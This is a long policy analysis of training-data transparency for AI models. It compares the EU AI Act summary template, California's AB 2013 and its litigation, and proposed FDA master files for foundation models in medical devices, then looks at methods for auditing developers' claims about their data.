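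The list of domains is the most useful field for someone who wants to know whether a developer used their work. If the crawl covered 20 million domains, the developer would have to list the 2 million that supplied the most content. Those would probably account for most of the text, but an illustrator's small personal website is more likely to be among the other 18 million. Small and medium-sized companies only have to list the largest 5% of domains or 1,000, whichever is lower. The European Commission recommends that developers answer rightsholders who ask about a particular domain, but doesn't require them to.

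A developer can avoid listing domains by using someone else's crawl. The Commission counts a snapshot of Common Crawl as a public dataset, which the developer only has to name and link to. The illustrator could then search Common Crawl's index for the website. A match would show that the page was available to the developer, but not that it passed the developer's filters.

Synthetic text can also hide sources, including the crawled pages that a model rewrote for this corpus. The Commission excludes the use of AI to "clean or enrich" data from the synthetic section, so a developer could dispute whether a rewritten page belongs there. The Commission also wants a general description of the training data behind unreleased generating models, where it is known and people need it to exercise their rights, to stop developers from using synthetic data to get around the other sections. The developer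 would do better to state that half of its synthetic text came from its web crawl.

Providers of models already on the market when the duty began, on 2 August 2025, have until 2 August 2027 to publish the summary. They may leave gaps if the information is unavailable or would be disproportionately hard to retrieve, but must state and justify each one. A provider that trains a model on more data should update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant.

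The Commission can now fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its AI Office can check whether a provider has completed the template correctly, but it will not check whether particular works were in the training data.

### California's AB 2013 and the lawsuit over it

Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) explains that California's AB 2013 covers generative AI publicly available to Californians and requires the developer's summary to address twelve topics. These include the sources or owners of the datasets, the approximate number of data points, whether the data contain copyrighted or personal material, the collection period, and whether the developer used synthetic data.

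Two of California's topics come closer to device practice than anything in the EU template. Developers must explain how the datasets serve the system's intended purpose, and whether and why they cleaned or modified the data. But California does not require a list of domains. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) says that an illustrator may learn of a dataset and a collection period to investigate, but that the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works.

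xAI sued to block the law on 29 December 2025, three days before it took effect. It argued that training datasets are trade secrets that are "valuable precisely because they are not public", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* reports that xAI also relied on the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments, which protect free speech, property and due process.

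In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* stresses that the ruling did not settle whether the law is constitutional. The judge decided only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. The company appealed, and on 18 November it asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, to reverse the decision. The court had not ruled by 28 November, according to Popular AI. For now, California can enforce the law against xAI.

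xAI's argument is strongest where disclosure would help a competitor copy its work, for example by revealing the exact mixture of data or an unusual supplier. It is much weaker for a statement that a developer used web pages, licensed books and chatbot conversations, since competitors already assume as much. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a brief supporting the law, argues that such disclosures help people make informed decisions as consumers and citizens. A summary as general as that would tell them little, though, so the law's value depends on how much detail California insists on.

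### What model developers have published

Developers were slow to use the EU template. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for every summary published by 12 January 2026 and found five (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*). None came from a major provider, although many major providers had released updated models since the template appeared. The Commission could not yet impose fines. Providers might also have argued that an updated model was still the same model they had sold before August 2025, which would give them until August 2027 to publish a summary.

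Blankvoort and colleagues built a checklist of 242 measures to assess public summaries of training data. Of these measures, 46 concern scraped data. The checklist covers whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and whether people can find and understand it. A developer could use it to find vague or missing answers before publishing, although a summary with no gaps can still contain errors.

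California's law seems to have prompted more activity. *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a page by CAIDP, an advocacy group that follows the lawsuit, says OpenAI and Anthropic are among the companies working to comply.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere, scores major developers out of 100 on what they disclose about their data, models and use. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The researchers had changed some of the questions and added companies, so the fall overstates how much any one developer changed. xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14 in 2025, but IBM scored 95, which shows that a commercial developer can disclose far more than most do. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

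### The same five facts in two summaries

Suppose that hospitals A and B license their 9,000 development images to a frontier developer as well as to the X-ray company. The frontier developer adds them to 2 billion other images and trains a general-purpose model. The X-ray company writes an FDA-style model card, and the frontier developer fills in the EU template:

| Fact | X-ray company's model card | Frontier developer's EU summary |
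|---|---|---|
| Hospital A supplied 5,000 images and hospital B supplied 4,000 | "9,000 chest X-rays from two hospitals" | "Over 1 billion images"; licensed images: "Yes" |
| The hospitals took the images from 2020 to 2024 | No field | Only the latest date for all the training data, such as "03/2026" |
| Only 2% of the patients were under 18 | "Known gap: few children" | Needed only if relevant, practicable and readily available |
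| Two radiologists labelled each image, and a third settled disagreements | "Reference standard: two radiologists, with a third for disagreements" | No field for licensed data |
| The contracts allow commercial training, but the patients did not give individual consent | No field | Licensed images: "Yes"; nothing about the patients |

A doctor could learn from the card that the software may be unreliable for children, but not whether the images predate hospital B's new scanners. A patient of hospital A could not learn from either document that the hospital had shared the X-rays. The EU summary includes the images only in a total, so a reader who guessed that the licensed data included X-rays still could not tell how many there were or whom they showed.

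This matters to companies that want to build medical products on the general-purpose model, because they need to know whether it was trained on chest X-rays, from which years and from what kinds of patients. If its contracts allow, the frontier developer could tell them in the template's optional comments box: "Licensed images include about 9,000 chest X-rays from two hospitals, taken 2020–2024; 2% of patients under 18; labels by radiologists." This would not reveal the hospitals' names or the overall data mixture.

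The developer could use the same box to give a rough breakdown of its text, such as "web pages 60–80%, licensed text 5–15%". These ranges are too wide for a competitor to copy the mixture, but readers would learn much more from them than from a band that runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. The developer could also borrow the "known gaps" entry from the FDA's card and list the languages, regions and subjects for which it has little data. Customers who know about these gaps in advance can test for them before they release a product. The Commission doesn't require such a list, and a developer may worry that it will put customers off, but customers will run into the gaps anyway.

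## Giving a regulator confidential information about a model used in other products

Developers leave many facts out of their public summaries because competitors would read them, but they could give these facts to a regulator that keeps them confidential. Device makers that build on another company's model have the most to gain from this, because the FDA asks them for details of the training data that only the supplier knows.

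### Questions that a device maker cannot answer

In its January 2025 draft, the FDA recommends that manufacturers using a pretrained model specify what dataset the model was trained on and how they obtained it. The FDA also recommends describing each model in the device in enough detail for a "competent AI practitioner" to produce an equivalent one, including its architecture (how its parts are arranged), its parameters and the settings used in training.

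The X-ray company could do all this if it had trained its own model. Suppose instead that it sends its images to a frontier model on the developer's servers. It can say that it obtained version 3.1 under a contract in March 2026, but it cannot name the pretraining data or describe the architecture, because the developer has published neither. Even with a full description, another practitioner would need the same data and a very large budget to produce an equivalent model.

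The developer could not fully answer the question about data either. In a November 2024 summary for its advisory committee, the FDA noted that generative AI datasets are often so large that developers typically cannot know everything in them. A developer with a good source register could name the datasets and web domains but could not describe every page.

The X-ray company may propose other evidence, and the FDA encourages manufacturers to discuss such plans before they submit. But a reviewer who knows nothing about the model may still not know which faults to look for. According to Hall Render, the FDA recognises that a supplier's model may affect what a device refuses to do, how it formats its answers and which version is running.

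### How master files work for drugs and devices

Drug makers have long had a similar problem with their suppliers. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, gave MedTech Dive the example of a gel capsule. Its manufacturer may not want customers to know the ingredients or the process, but the FDA needs to know them to assess a drug that comes in the capsule. The manufacturer can send that information directly to the FDA in a master file.

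The FDA stores the file and usually reviews it only when another company's application relies on it. The capsule manufacturer gives the drug maker a letter authorising the FDA to consult the file, and the drug maker includes the letter in its application. If a reviewer finds a problem in the file, the FDA sends the details to the capsule manufacturer and tells the drug maker only that the file is deficient. The FDA never approves the file itself, and it may find the same file adequate for one drug and inadequate for another.

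Under the drug regulations, a supplier that changes its file must notify every company it has authorised to use the file, early enough for them to amend their own applications. The same duty would be useful for AI models, because developers change them more often than manufacturers change capsules.

Device master files work in much the same way and can describe a component, a material, a factory or a process. The FDA also accepts master files in support of petitions for food and colour additives. The idea of using master files for AI models predates the August 2026 discussion paper. Innolitics says that in the minutes of its preliminary consultation with the FDA in 2024, the agency suggested a master file for a model used as a component of another company's device.

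Capsules are an imperfect comparison because a drug maker can test each batch against a short specification of properties such as how quickly the capsules dissolve. No specification that short describes a frontier model, so a reviewer who has read the model's file still has to see how the model behaves in the finished device.

### What a foundation model file would contain

In the discussion paper, the FDA asks whether developers of foundation models, and the platforms that offer them, should be able to file information about a model voluntarily. Hall Render lists the proposed contents, which include supported uses, known limitations and results on health care benchmarks. The other items would help a reviewer of the X-ray software in different ways:

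| Item in the file | What the reviewer could find out |
|---|---|
| Architecture | Whether the model shrinks large images first, which could hide a small lung collapse |
| Training data provenance | Whether the data included chest X-rays, and from which hospitals and years |
| Known failures in health care | Whether the model tends to report a disease just because the user mentioned it |
| Results by subgroup | Whether the model does worse on images of children |
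| Safeguards | Whether a safety filter sometimes refuses medical images |
| Commitments on updates | How long the X-ray company would have to test a new version |
| Availability of audit logs | Whether the company could find out which version produced a particular answer |

The X-ray company would still have to show that its own product is safe and effective. But a good file could save it and other device makers from each trying to obtain the same information. If 50 companies used the same model, the developer could write one file and 50 letters instead of negotiating 50 exchanges of trade secrets.

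How much a reviewer learns will depend on what the FDA accepts as "training data provenance". A developer with a ten-trillion-token corpus could write "web pages, licensed text, code, synthetic text and user conversations", or it could submit its whole source register. Covington says that developers might provide the information through model cards. If they resubmitted the cards they already publish, reviewers would learn almost nothing new. The FDA should specify a minimum level of detail and require more detail about the data that matters most to medical products.

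In the previous section's example, hospitals A and B licensed 9,000 X-rays to a frontier developer, whose public summary did not mention them. The developer could name both hospitals in a master file. A reviewer could then see that hospital C, which supplied the X-ray company's test images, was not among the licensed sources. The reviewer would also need to know whether the web crawl included images from hospital C.

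Confidentiality creates a problem if the model was trained on some of the X-ray company's test images. The FDA would know that the test was not independent, but the company would not know which images were affected and might learn of the problem only after paying for the test. The developer could avoid this by offering to check for overlap beforehand, without either side handing over its data. The company would send a digital fingerprint of each test image, of a type that changes little when someone resizes the image, and the developer would report which ones matched its training data.

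Device makers may not have to wait for new guidance. The master file programme already exists, and Lenz thinks the FDA's premarket proposals appear to fit within its existing processes. Covington notes that the FDA authorised the first change control plans in 2020, before Congress wrote them into law. A developer that submits a master file now could similarly help establish the practice for foundation models.

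### Why developers might not file

The FDA doubts that many developers would volunteer. In its question on master files, it refers to developers' "limited incentive to disclose", as quoted by Innolitics, and asks what would make a voluntary file useful.

The developer may have little financial reason to give the regulator a confidential file. Suppose the X-ray company sends the developer 1 million images a year and pays 2 cents for each, or $20,000 in total. Fifty such customers would bring in $1 million, which is 0.01% of revenue for a developer that earns $10 billion. For that revenue, the developer would have to prepare the file, keep it current and accept some risk of a leak.

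A developer might also worry that listing "reading chest X-rays" as a supported use would make its model look like a medical device. A detailed list of sources could also help a rightsholder who sues the developer over copyright. The FDA's promise of confidentiality would not stop a court from ordering the developer to produce its own copy. The FDA could ease the first worry by stating that a master file is not evidence of intended use, but it can do little about the second.

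Innolitics thinks openness could help a developer compete for medical customers. This is most plausible for companies that sell mainly to device makers. HOPPR, for example, offers a medical foundation model as a platform for other companies to build on, according to Innolitics' *Foundation Models in AI SaMD* (2026). Such a company could lose a large part of its business if its customers could not get their products authorised, while a developer of a general chatbot would lose very little.

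The FDA could make files more valuable by telling device makers which tests they could skip if their supplier had filed one. Suppose a file showed that the pretraining data contained no images from hospital C. The X-ray company could then use its 2,000 existing test images, while a competitor without such a file would have to collect new ones. If new images cost $50 each to obtain and label, the company would save $100,000, or five years of fees to the developer, and could afford to pay for access to the file.

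The alternative, compulsory filing, would be hard to impose under device law because the FDA regulates medical devices and not the general-purpose models used in them. A device maker could also choose a model whose weights it can download, which would let it control the version and inspect the architecture. But developers of open models often don't disclose their training data either.

### What the comments on the FDA's proposal asked for

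The FDA received more than 500 comments on the discussion paper, which gave widely varying advice, according to *GenAI*, a report from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society. Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, lists patients, health care providers and device companies among the commenters.

Vaidya (2026) reported in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups want technology companies, not doctors, to be responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices. The groups argue that the companies that make the tools are best equipped to evaluate them. This argument is persuasive for the finished device, which a hospital cannot easily test before buying. But when one company makes the device and another makes the model, "technology companies" could mean either. Under the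 FDA's proposal, the device maker would be responsible even for faults in a model that it cannot inspect. The providers' argument therefore also supports giving device makers more information, or making model developers share the responsibility.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby whose members include both device makers and foundation model providers, responded to the FDA in a letter, *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). The Chamber supports the FDA's goal but warns that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools, discourage investment and help foreign competitors. It wants the FDA to evaluate devices on specific tasks under defined conditions of use, not on broad claims of "competency", and to develop its evaluation standards with industry and standards bodies.

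If the FDA did this, a master file would be supporting evidence and would matter less than tests of the finished device. That seems right, because a developer's account of its data cannot show that the X-ray software finds collapsed lungs. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also objects to rules under which a small difference between products greatly changes what their makers must do. The FDA could create such a rule by treating every device without a master file as high-risk. Letting device makers skip particular tests, as in the hospital C example, would be more proportionate.

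Some of the disagreement predates the discussion paper. After the advisory committee's meeting in November 2024, AdvaMed, which represents device manufacturers, argued that the FDA already had sufficient means to regulate generative AI before and after sale. The American College of Radiology said that the agency needed to update its pathways (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*). Both could be partly right about master files, because the FDA has a programme for them but has not yet listed what a file about an AI model must contain.

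### Devices already built on foundation models

In January and February 2026, the FDA cleared two Aidoc products that use foundation models to flag urgent findings on CT scans. Innolitics found that their public 510(k) summaries were the only two to use the term "foundation model" by 1 May 2026. Both summaries say the product is based on such a model, but Innolitics quotes nothing from either about the data used for pretraining.

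Aidoc announced that an earlier product, which flags rib fractures, was based on its CARE1 foundation model. The FDA's public summary describes the product as a "deep learning algorithm" trained on labelled images. A hospital that read only the summary would not know that a foundation model was involved, so it would have no reason to ask about that model's data.

Innolitics counts 14 cleared devices that use foundation models or similar designs, which is probably too many. It inferred eight of them from press releases, research papers or the range of conditions the product covers. One of the eight is Paige Prostate, although Innolitics says this product predates Paige's foundation model and uses an older design. The public record is most informative about Apple's feature for detecting high blood pressure. According to the FDA summary, Apple used self-supervised learning, in which a model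 learns from data without labels. Innolitics reports that the data came from more than 86,000 people.

Innolitics believes that manufacturers use familiar terms on purpose, to make a new product look more like the older one they compare it to in their 510(k) and to tell competitors less. It offers no direct evidence of their motives, but similarity helps a 510(k) succeed, so manufacturers have a reason not to draw attention to a new kind of model. Innolitics expects devices that use foundation models to be easier to find once the FDA tags them, as it plans to do.

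Aidoc and Apple developed their own models, so they can answer the FDA's questions about pretraining. A device maker that uses another company's model needs a different approach. The UpDoc product mentioned earlier suggests one, because its language model handles only the conversation. Reviewers can check the product's fixed protocol line by line without knowing how the model was trained. They still have to test the conversation, because if a patient says "fifteen" and the model records "fifty", even a correct protocol will apply its rules to the wrong number.

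### What the EU requires developers to share

In the EU, the developer of a closed general-purpose model must prepare much of this information even if it expects no medical customers, because Article 53 of the AI Act requires two sets of documentation.

The first set, in Annex XI, is for the Commission's AI Office and national authorities, which receive it on request. It must cover the architecture, the number of parameters, the training methods and the energy used. The developer must also give the type, origin, amount and main characteristics of the data, and explain how it obtained, selected and cleaned the data and checked for unsuitable sources and detectable biases.

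The second set, in Annex XII, is for companies that want to build the model into their own AI systems. It must help them understand what the model can and cannot do and meet their own legal duties, but the developer may protect its trade secrets. The developer must tell them the type and origin of the data and how it was cleaned, but not how much data there was or how it was checked for bias.

The Code of Practice that the Commission published in July 2025 combines both sets in a Model Documentation Form, which marks each item as intended for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream companies. Developers that sign the Code's transparency chapter agree to fill in the form, update it and keep old versions for ten years after the model's release. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so both must meet Article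 53 in some other way.

The form's entry for the origin of the data is mainly a list of source types to tick. The developer with the ten-trillion-token corpus would tick web crawling, public datasets, third-party datasets, user data and synthetic data. That is nearly every kind of source, so the X-ray company would learn little it could not have guessed. But signatories also agree to answer further requests from downstream companies, normally within 14 days, if the companies need the information to understand the model or comply with the Act. The X-ray company should therefore ask specific questions, such as whether the data included chest X-rays and when collection ended. If its contract allows, it could also send the answers to the FDA.

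Neither annex requires information on known failures in health care or on medical results by subgroup, and the notified body that assesses the X-ray company's product is not among the form's recipients. A national authority investigating a high-risk system can ask the AI Office for information about the underlying model, but this does not help a notified body assessing a product before sale. The body would have to rely on what the X-ray company has obtained, or on confidential material the developer agrees to send it directly.

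### Whether one file could serve several regulators

The FDA and the AI Office need mostly the same facts about a model, so a developer could write a common core and add a short part for each regulator. An identical file would suit neither, because the FDA wants to know whether the model might fail in a medical product, while the AI Office also supervises copyright policies and systemic risks.

Suppliers of drug ingredients already give regulators confidential information about ingredients used in other companies' products. Regulators in the United States, the EU and Japan accept drug applications in a shared format, the Common Technical Document, which has one regional module and four common ones. The EU also divides master files for active ingredients into two parts. The drug maker sees the open part, which must contain enough for it to take responsibility for the ingredient's quality.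 Only the regulator sees the restricted part. This division would suit AI models well, because a device maker cannot take responsibility for a product if the model's supplier tells it nothing.

For the X-ray company's supplier, the parts might look like this:

| Part | X-ray company | FDA | AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version, data cut-off date and notice of updates | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sources of training data | Types and approximate shares | Full register | Full register |
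| Medical training data | Amounts, dates and patient groups | The same, with hospital names | On request |
| Failures and subgroup results in health care | Yes | Yes | On request |
| Rights to use the data and website opt-outs | Summary | Summary | Full record |

The developer would need a separate file for every model version still in use. Its newest model might be version 4.0 while the X-ray company still uses 3.1, and an FDA reviewer who read the file for 4.0 could draw the wrong conclusions about the device. Each core should therefore include the model's exact version number and a digital fingerprint of the document, so two regulators can confirm they have the same text.

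The developer would have to send the file to each regulator itself or consent to the regulators sharing it. The AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with foreign regulators under suitable agreements, but a developer has little reason to wait for such an agreement because it can reuse its own documents without anyone's permission.

A common core would save work and make it harder for a developer to tell one regulator that its data contain no patient records while telling another that they do. But any mistake in it would reach every regulator. If the source register wrongly described the licensed X-rays as public data, for instance, the FDA and the AI Office would both receive the error, and comparing their copies would not reveal it.

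## Auditing what the developer says about its data

If a developer gives two regulators the same mistaken record, they can discover the mistake only by checking the record against something else, such as a contract, a hospital's log or the data themselves. Device regulators can do this, though they rarely trace a claim all the way back to its source. For frontier models, the legal powers to make such checks are newer, and researchers are still developing the technical methods.

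### What FDA reviewers and inspectors check

FDA reviewers read the marketing submission and send the manufacturer questions about anything missing or inconsistent. If the X-ray company lists 2,000 test images in one table and 1,960 in another, a reviewer will probably ask why. The company answers from its own records, which the reviewer normally doesn't see.

Inspectors can see the records, but for most AI devices they visit only after the product is on sale, if at all. The FDA's *The Review and Inspection of Premarket Approval Application Manufacturing Information and Operations* (2008) explains that the agency does not ordinarily inspect a manufacturer before deciding on a 510(k). It often does inspect before deciding on the riskiest devices, which need premarket approval. It aims to complete those inspections within 45 days of assigning them in the United States and 60 days abroad.

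FDA inspectors began working under a new regulation on 2 February 2026. It incorporates ISO 13485, the international standard for device makers' quality systems, and specifically requires risk management, according to the FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* (2026). European manufacturers already use the standard, so a company can run one quality system for both the US and European markets. The regulation also ended an exemption that had let companies withhold internal and supplier audits from inspectors. An inspector can now ask to see any audit the X-ray company did of the firm that labelled its images.

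How much an inspector covers depends on the type of visit. The FDA's *Inspection of Medical Device Manufacturers* (2026) requires a first routine inspection to cover a fixed list of topics, including design validation and software validation. On later routine visits, the inspector has to examine only one topic in each of six areas, chosen according to the risks to patients. An inspector who chooses design inputs might not open the records of how the company tested its software.

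Inspectors also may not use their written observations to criticise the adequacy, safety or effectiveness of a design. They can record only whether the company has adequate procedures and follows them. If the X-ray company promised to keep hospital C's images away from its engineers, and the access log shows that an engineer opened them, the inspector can record that. But if the company followed its procedures and tested on only 50 images, the inspector cannot list the small test set as a design fault. Reviewers make that judgment, usually without having seen the access log.

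Lenz identifies another gap in the new regulation. A design change triggers new checks after release, but a generative device's performance can drift without any deliberate change.

### Following one claim back to the hospital

Records are useful to an inspector only if nobody can change them without leaving a trace. ISO 13485 requires changes to a record to remain identifiable. The FDA's regulation on electronic records, Part 11, also calls for a time-stamped trail showing who created, changed or deleted an entry, although the agency has used discretion in enforcing the trail requirement since 2003. If someone changes an image's label from "no collapse" to "collapse", the system should keep both labels, the person's name and the time. This doesn't help if the label was wrong when it was first entered.

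Suppose the X-ray company states in its submission that its test set contains 2,000 images from hospital C, and that 100 of them show a collapsed lung. An auditor could follow the claim through five records:

| Record | Who holds it | What the auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing submission | FDA and company | Whether the numbers agree throughout the file |
| Dataset list, with version number | Company | Whether it has 2,000 entries, 100 of them positive, and no patients from the development data |
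| Labelling record | Company or contractor | Who labelled each image, and whether anyone changed a label after seeing the software's answer |
| Transfer log | Company and hospital C | How many images the hospital sent |
| Image archive and patient record | Hospital C | Whether the image is genuine and a CT scan or doctor's note supports the label |

If the transfer log shows that hospital C sent 2,140 images, the auditor has to find out what happened to the other 140. The submission would look the same whether the company excluded children under a rule it wrote beforehand or engineers removed images that the software got wrong. Removing those images would make the reported detection rate meaningless.

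The last record is the hardest to reach because the company has only coded patient numbers, and only the hospital can match them to people. The FDA can inspect clinical study sites through a separate programme, but it may never visit a hospital that supplies old images, so an audit will often stop at the transfer log.

### What notified bodies ask, and who pays them

Auditors visit European manufacturers more often. Under the MDR, the notified body must audit the manufacturer at least once a year and make an unannounced visit at least once every five years. To show manufacturers what to expect, notified bodies published a joint questionnaire, Team-NB's *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Devices* (2024). Its use is voluntary, and it does not yet cover the AI Act's specific requirements.

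Many of the questions are about whether a procedure works in practice. Notified bodies ask how the manufacturer makes sure that records it meant to exclude have been removed, and what it does when a patient withdraws consent. They ask how it checks that the people labelling images remain "capable and willing" to do the job. They also ask for records showing which datasets were used to train, tune and test the model.

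The most useful thing an auditor can ask is whether the manufacturer can reproduce its test results. The X-ray company could run the stored version of its software on the stored test images while the auditor watches. If the company reported a detection rate of 88% and now gets 81%, the software, the images or the labels have changed. A matching result is good evidence that the company kept the right files, but it doesn't show that the labels are correct.

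Notified bodies have few rules to enforce on data labelling. Team-NB cites no law or standard for five of the eight questions on the subject, so an auditor who thinks the labellers had too little training may struggle to name a rule that the manufacturer broke.

Manufacturers also choose and pay their notified bodies, which gives each body a reason not to be the strictest. The FDA charges for reviews too, but manufacturers can't take their business to a competing agency. In Europe's best-known failure, the French company PIP filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone for years while a notified body, TÜV Rheinland, certified its quality system. Employees hid the silicone before announced audits, and French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010. Unannounced visits are partly a response to that case.

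A similar lesson for data auditors is to examine the data as well as the paperwork. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, will make this easier by giving notified bodies full access to the training, validation and test datasets of high-risk systems where relevant to their work, subject to security safeguards. Manufacturers should ensure their contracts with hospitals allow this access before the rules begin to apply to devices in 2028.

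### Unreliable data that the FDA has caught

In February 2024 the FDA warned that more and more outside laboratories were producing test data that were made up, copied from other companies' submissions or otherwise unreliable. The FDA's *Fraudulent and Unreliable Laboratory Testing Data in Premarket Submissions* (2024) says that such data cast doubt on the whole submission and had prevented the agency from authorising devices. The agency sent warning letters to two Chinese laboratories that September, according to Lenz's *Medical Device Notification Warns of Continued Data Integrity Concerns* (2025).

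Bloomberg Law's *FDA's Device Center Rejects Data From Two Facilities in China* (2025) reported that in May 2025 the FDA rejected data from two laboratories, Mid-Link in Tianjin and one linked to Soochow University. The FDA's *Notifications on Data Integrity* states that the agency will refuse every study from either laboratory until that laboratory has dealt with the problems. Emergo by UL, a consultancy, counts five laboratories that the FDA has identified as sources of unreliable data.

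The FDA could notice copied results because it holds files from many companies. It accepts that a single manufacturer may not be able to tell when a laboratory has reused someone else's numbers, but it expects manufacturers to question obviously improbable results. An authority that held fingerprints of several frontier developers' datasets could likewise notice, for example, that two developers had attributed the same files to different sources.

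The laboratories were testing things like whether materials irritate the body, not AI software. Inspections have also found weak evidence for software. In May 2025 the FDA sent a warning letter to NeuroSync, which makes a headset for assessing eye movements. According to RAPS (2025), inspectors concluded that the company's design procedures did not ensure accurate eye tracking. The software was supposed to warn users and withhold results when the data were poor, but the company had not tested whether it did.

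Hogan Lovells, a law firm, describes a letter to a company whose AI diagnostic device had no marketing authorisation and which had not developed significant parts of a quality system. More generally, Covington (2026) found that seven of the 17 device warning letters it reviewed from early 2026 alleged failures in design controls, the procedures that would normally cover a device's datasets.

None of these cases involves a false account of AI training data. This may be because manufacturers report their data honestly, or because inspectors seldom trace the data far enough to detect a false account.

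### What recalls show about clinical validation

Recalls are another way to learn whether the evidence behind a device was good enough. In the United States, a recall can mean correcting a product, for example with a software update, or removing it from use. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 AI-enabled devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. They found 182 recalls involving 60 devices (6.3%). Of the recalls, 109 were for diagnostic or measurement errors, and 79 (43.4%) came within a year of clearance, about twice the proportion reported for 510(k) devices in general.

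The researchers also checked whether each device's FDA summary reported any clinical validation, either on existing patient data or in a prospective trial. After adjustment for company type, year of clearance and medical specialty, devices without reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7) compared with devices that had it. If 4% of devices with reported validation were recalled, the rate for similar devices without it would be about 10%.

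This is reasonable evidence that clinical testing matters, but it is weaker than it looks from the figures. The researchers relied on public summaries, so some of the "unvalidated" devices may have had tests that only the FDA saw. Of the recalls, 27 were for physical or biochemical hazards, which better data would hardly have prevented. Publicly traded companies made 53.2% of the devices but accounted for 91.8% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push them to launch too early, but these companies may also sell more complex machines or report problems more readily. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it "is not able to confirm" the study's numbers.

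*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren and Caiani, 2026), a later study of 903 devices, supports the same conclusion. It found that missing information on clinical studies was associated with a higher chance of recall. The two studies probably cover many of the same devices, so the second is only partly independent confirmation.

Neither study measured how well manufacturers had documented their training data. A company could document the source of every image and still sell software that fails in a busy emergency department. Lee and colleagues propose prospective testing, or clearances that expire unless the manufacturer supplies confirmatory data.

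### Who can audit a frontier developer

The European Commission's AI Office has the strongest powers. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can require a provider to hand over its technical documentation and any further information needed to assess compliance. The documentation must describe where the training data came from and how the provider selected them. The Commission can fine providers that give incorrect or misleading answers.

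Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a model if the provider's documents are not enough or if it needs to investigate systemic risks. It can appoint independent experts and request access to the model through the provider's programming interface or other technical means, including source code. Article 92 does not mention datasets, although the AI Act expressly gives notified bodies access to the datasets of high-risk systems. The AI Office could try to obtain samples of training data as "further information", but a provider might argue that a written description is enough. The Act does not require regular audits, so a provider may never be audited.

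Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), but they may not cover training data. The Illinois law, SB 315, focuses on safety frameworks, as the California and New York laws do. An auditor would therefore probably look at training data only if the developer's framework includes a promise about it, such as a promise to remove material on biological weapons.

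A proposed federal law would set lower requirements for evaluators. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would not require evaluators to have a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). Because the bill targets catastrophic risk, evaluators would have little reason to check most claims about data.

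The PIP case shows that licensing doesn't guarantee good audits, but a state can withdraw a notified body's designation if its work is poor. A government has no such sanction against evaluators who need no licence. A developer that wants outsiders to trust its source register would still do well to commission an audit, publish who paid for it, and let the auditor choose which entries to check.

### Fingerprints and proofs of training

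An auditor needs to know that the files on the developer's servers today are the ones used to train the model. The simplest safeguard is a manifest, a list with a digital fingerprint, or hash, of every document. The developer can combine the hashes in pairs, then repeat this with the results until one hash remains. If the developer deposits that hash with a regulator before training, changing even one word of a document later will produce a different final hash.

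The manifest needs little storage, since 32-byte hashes of 10 billion documents take up 320 gigabytes. To show that a document is on the list, the developer needs to reveal only about 34 other hashes, or roughly 1 kilobyte. But a manifest shows only that the list has not changed. The developer could also have trained the model on files that are not on the list, or entered a false source for files that are.

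To prove what went into the model, the developer has to expose some of the training process. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes how to do this. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals, along with the order of the data and the random settings. An auditor can then repeat selected stretches of training and compare the results. The auditor can also check a claim that certain documents were used just before a copy was saved. That copy should predict those documents unusually well, because a model briefly predicts recent training data better than older data.

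Repeating training is expensive, and spot checks usually miss small deceptions. Suppose a developer divides a $100 million training run into 1,000 equal stretches and uses undeclared data in five of them. An auditor who repeats 10 random stretches spends about $1 million but has only about a 5% chance of choosing at least one of the five. Different chips can also produce slightly different results from the same data, so the auditor has to allow for some mismatch.

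With a zero-knowledge proof, a developer can show that a committed dataset produced a given model without revealing either to the auditor. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Abbaszadeh and colleagues needed 15 minutes to prove one training step for an image model with 10 million parameters, though checking the proof took only 130 milliseconds. If proving time rose in proportion to the model's size, one step for a model with a trillion parameters would take nearly three years on the same equipment, and frontier training takes many thousands of steps.

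### Testing the model for traces of its data

Outsiders without access to the training files can look for traces of the data in the model. A membership test estimates whether a particular text was in the training data, usually from how confidently the model predicts it. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Duan and colleagues found that such tests barely beat guessing in most settings. Hayes and colleagues (2025) did better by training many comparison models, but their AUC stayed below 0.7 under practical conditions (guessing gives 0.5).

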